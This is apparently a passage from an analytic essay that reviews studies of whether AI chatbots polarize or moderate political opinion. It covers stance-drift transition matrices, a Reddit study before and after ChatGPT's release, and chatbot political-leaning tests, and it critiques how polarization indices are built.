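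Walter's second experiment, on immigration, compared a chatbot with a page of written arguments and with human persuaders, who could earn a dollar for changing their partner's opinion. The average distance from the midpoint fell significantly for the chatbot and the written text but not for the human persuaders, though the three did not differ significantly from one another. The persuaders' own opinions also moved closer to the midpoint, from an average of 1.87 points away to 1.75. They may have absorbed the moderate arguments on their list, but people chosen for not being at the midpoint would also tend to drift back towards it when asked again. The experiment had no untreated control group, so it cannot separate these explanations.

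### Counting moves between stances

All of these studies compare opinions before and after. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) instead count how often a stance moves from each position to each of the others, in text rather than in people's beliefs. They gave a language model a proposition and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and had it write a short argument for that stance. In a second call, the same model read the argument and picked the stance it expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each stance on 112 propositions.

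The result is a *transition matrix*, which gives the probability that a message with one stance comes out with another. The *stance preservation rate* is the average probability that the stance stays the same. With the default instructions, the highest rate among the nine models was 0.686, for GPT-4.1. The newer GPT-5.4 reached 0.593.

The average treats all five stances as equally common. This hides large differences for GPT-5.4, as we can see by applying its rates to the baseline B.

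| | Firmly against | Mildly against | Neutral | Mildly in favor | Firmly in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people in B | 10% | 40% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Messages that keep their stance | 98% | 14% | 70% | 15% | almost 100% |

The model nearly always keeps firm messages firm, and it usually turns mild ones into firm messages on the same side. If everyone in B sent one message through the model, 44 percent of the messages would keep their stance. At least 61 percent would come out at one of the two extremes, although only 15 percent of people in B are there. The messages would look much like S, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

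The matrix separates messages that became firmer from messages that switched sides. For GPT-5.4, 32.8 percent of all messages went from mild to firm on the same side, and only 1.8 percent switched sides. A before-and-after distribution would show that the extremes grew, but not whether the firm opposing messages had started as mild opposition or as support.

Opposite moves also cancel out when two distributions are compared. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 15.8 percent of messages went from mild to firm and 8.7 percent went from firm to mild, but the comparison would show only the difference. Another 18 percent switched sides, and those moves can also cancel out. A penalty on the transition counts would include all of these moves.

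The preservation rate counts a move from "agree" to "agree strongly" the same as a complete reversal, so transition counts also need an index that accounts for distance. In one attempted fix, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to check its work as an impartial reviewer would. The preservation rate rose from 0.593 to 0.637, but the share of "agree" messages that switched sides also rose, from 7.6 to 25.2 percent. A switch moves a message at least twice as far along the scale as a change from mild to firm, so weighting each move by its distance could cancel the improvement. Adding more reasoning raised the rate to 0.775 and removed most of the reversals, although polarization was still the most common error.

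Human readers might not perceive all of this drift. Nine people labeled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether to abandon the use of AI. When the assigned stance was "disagree", the model classified the arguments as strong disagreement, but most of the people did not. When it was "agree", all 20 arguments actually argued the opposite. So some of the drift comes from how the model writes arguments and some from how it classifies them. The test covered only one proposition, and nobody measured whether the arguments changed readers' opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues had to simulate that effect in their study of AI editing.

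### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, collected 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each one from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those each party used in Congress in 2021. They then compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 with the three months after, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier.

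By this measure, liberal-leaning authors became more liberal after the release and conservative-leaning authors became more conservative. The paper describes the effect as large enough to move a typical comment on either side into the most extreme 30 percent for that side. But the pattern changes when we use the paper's regression results to separate the two years. Positive numbers are shifts in the conservative direction.

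| Authors | Change a year earlier | Change around ChatGPT's release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Liberal-leaning, less active | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
| Conservative-leaning, less active | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

The two sides barely moved around ChatGPT's release. Almost the entire effect comes from the earlier year, when both sides moved towards the center. A penalty on change from the pre-release distribution would therefore be close to zero. If the baseline instead assumes that the earlier year's convergence would have repeated, the same comments count as polarization.

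That assumption may not hold. Wang and colleagues classified authors as liberal- or conservative-leaning from their comments between June 1 and December 1, 2021, a period that includes the earlier year's "before" months but not its "after" months. Some authors were placed in a group partly because of a few unusual comments, so their later comments would tend to be closer to the center even if their views were stable. Around ChatGPT's release, both the "before" and "after" months came long after the classification period, so most of this drift would already have happened.

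The drift should be strongest for authors with few comments, because their averages are least reliable, and the less active authors do show the largest effect. Wang and colleagues attribute this effect to ChatGPT instead, because these authors' comments also became longer and more like AI-written text than in the earlier year. They report that tests with other release dates found no polarization, which counts against explanations such as the midterm election. Those tests do not rule out drift, however, because the classification period ended at almost the same point in the calendar as ChatGPT's release, so drift would appear at that point too.

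The paper has more direct evidence on replies, which it sorted with a detector into those ChatGPT probably wrote and those people wrote. The likely AI replies leaned more strongly toward the view they were answering than the human ones did. Such replies reinforce the shared view between people on the same side and have a moderating effect between opponents, so the effect on spread depends on who replies to whom. However, the detector makes mistakes, and someone who pastes in an AI-written reply may not believe all of it.

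The result also depends on whether the index counts comments or authors. Neutral authors were 59 percent of all authors but wrote only 18 percent of the comments. An index of comments describes what a reader of the forum sees, while an index that counts each author once comes closer to describing the distribution of opinion among the forum's users. An AI could change the comment index without changing the author index by helping people with strong opinions post more often.

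### What chatbots say and what people believe

*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a March 2026 Financial Times article by Burn-Murdoch, found that all the chatbots tested nudged simulated users away from extreme positions. According to Hvylya, a news site that described the method, each chatbot discussed 61 topics from a large American survey with these users. Half of the users had profiles based on real Americans' beliefs, and polling on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer determined who talked to which chatbot. The analysis therefore shows how the chatbots respond to realistic opinions, but it does not measure whether any real person changed their mind.

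Even if real users responded in the same way, less extreme opinions would not guarantee smaller divisions between groups. According to Hvylya's headline, Grok nudges users to the right and GPT nudges them to the left. Suppose two equally large groups use different chatbots, and both start with an average opinion of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Each chatbot moves its users a tenth of the way towards the position it prefers, 0.4 for one and 0.6 for the other. The standard deviation of the whole population falls to 0.225, but a gap of 0.02 opens between the two groups' averages. An index of spread would therefore show depolarization, while an index of group divergence would rise.

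Studies of the models' own texts leave out even more of the process. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Most models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok deviated clearly on migration, crime and gender.

*DeliberationBench* tested six models, including Grok 4, on American issues. The six included models from five of the same six developers, in earlier or different versions. They did not differ significantly in how they changed people's opinions, and the standard deviation of those opinions rose. These results don't support the expectation that a model with unusual political texts has an unusual effect on its users, or that moderate models make their users more moderate.
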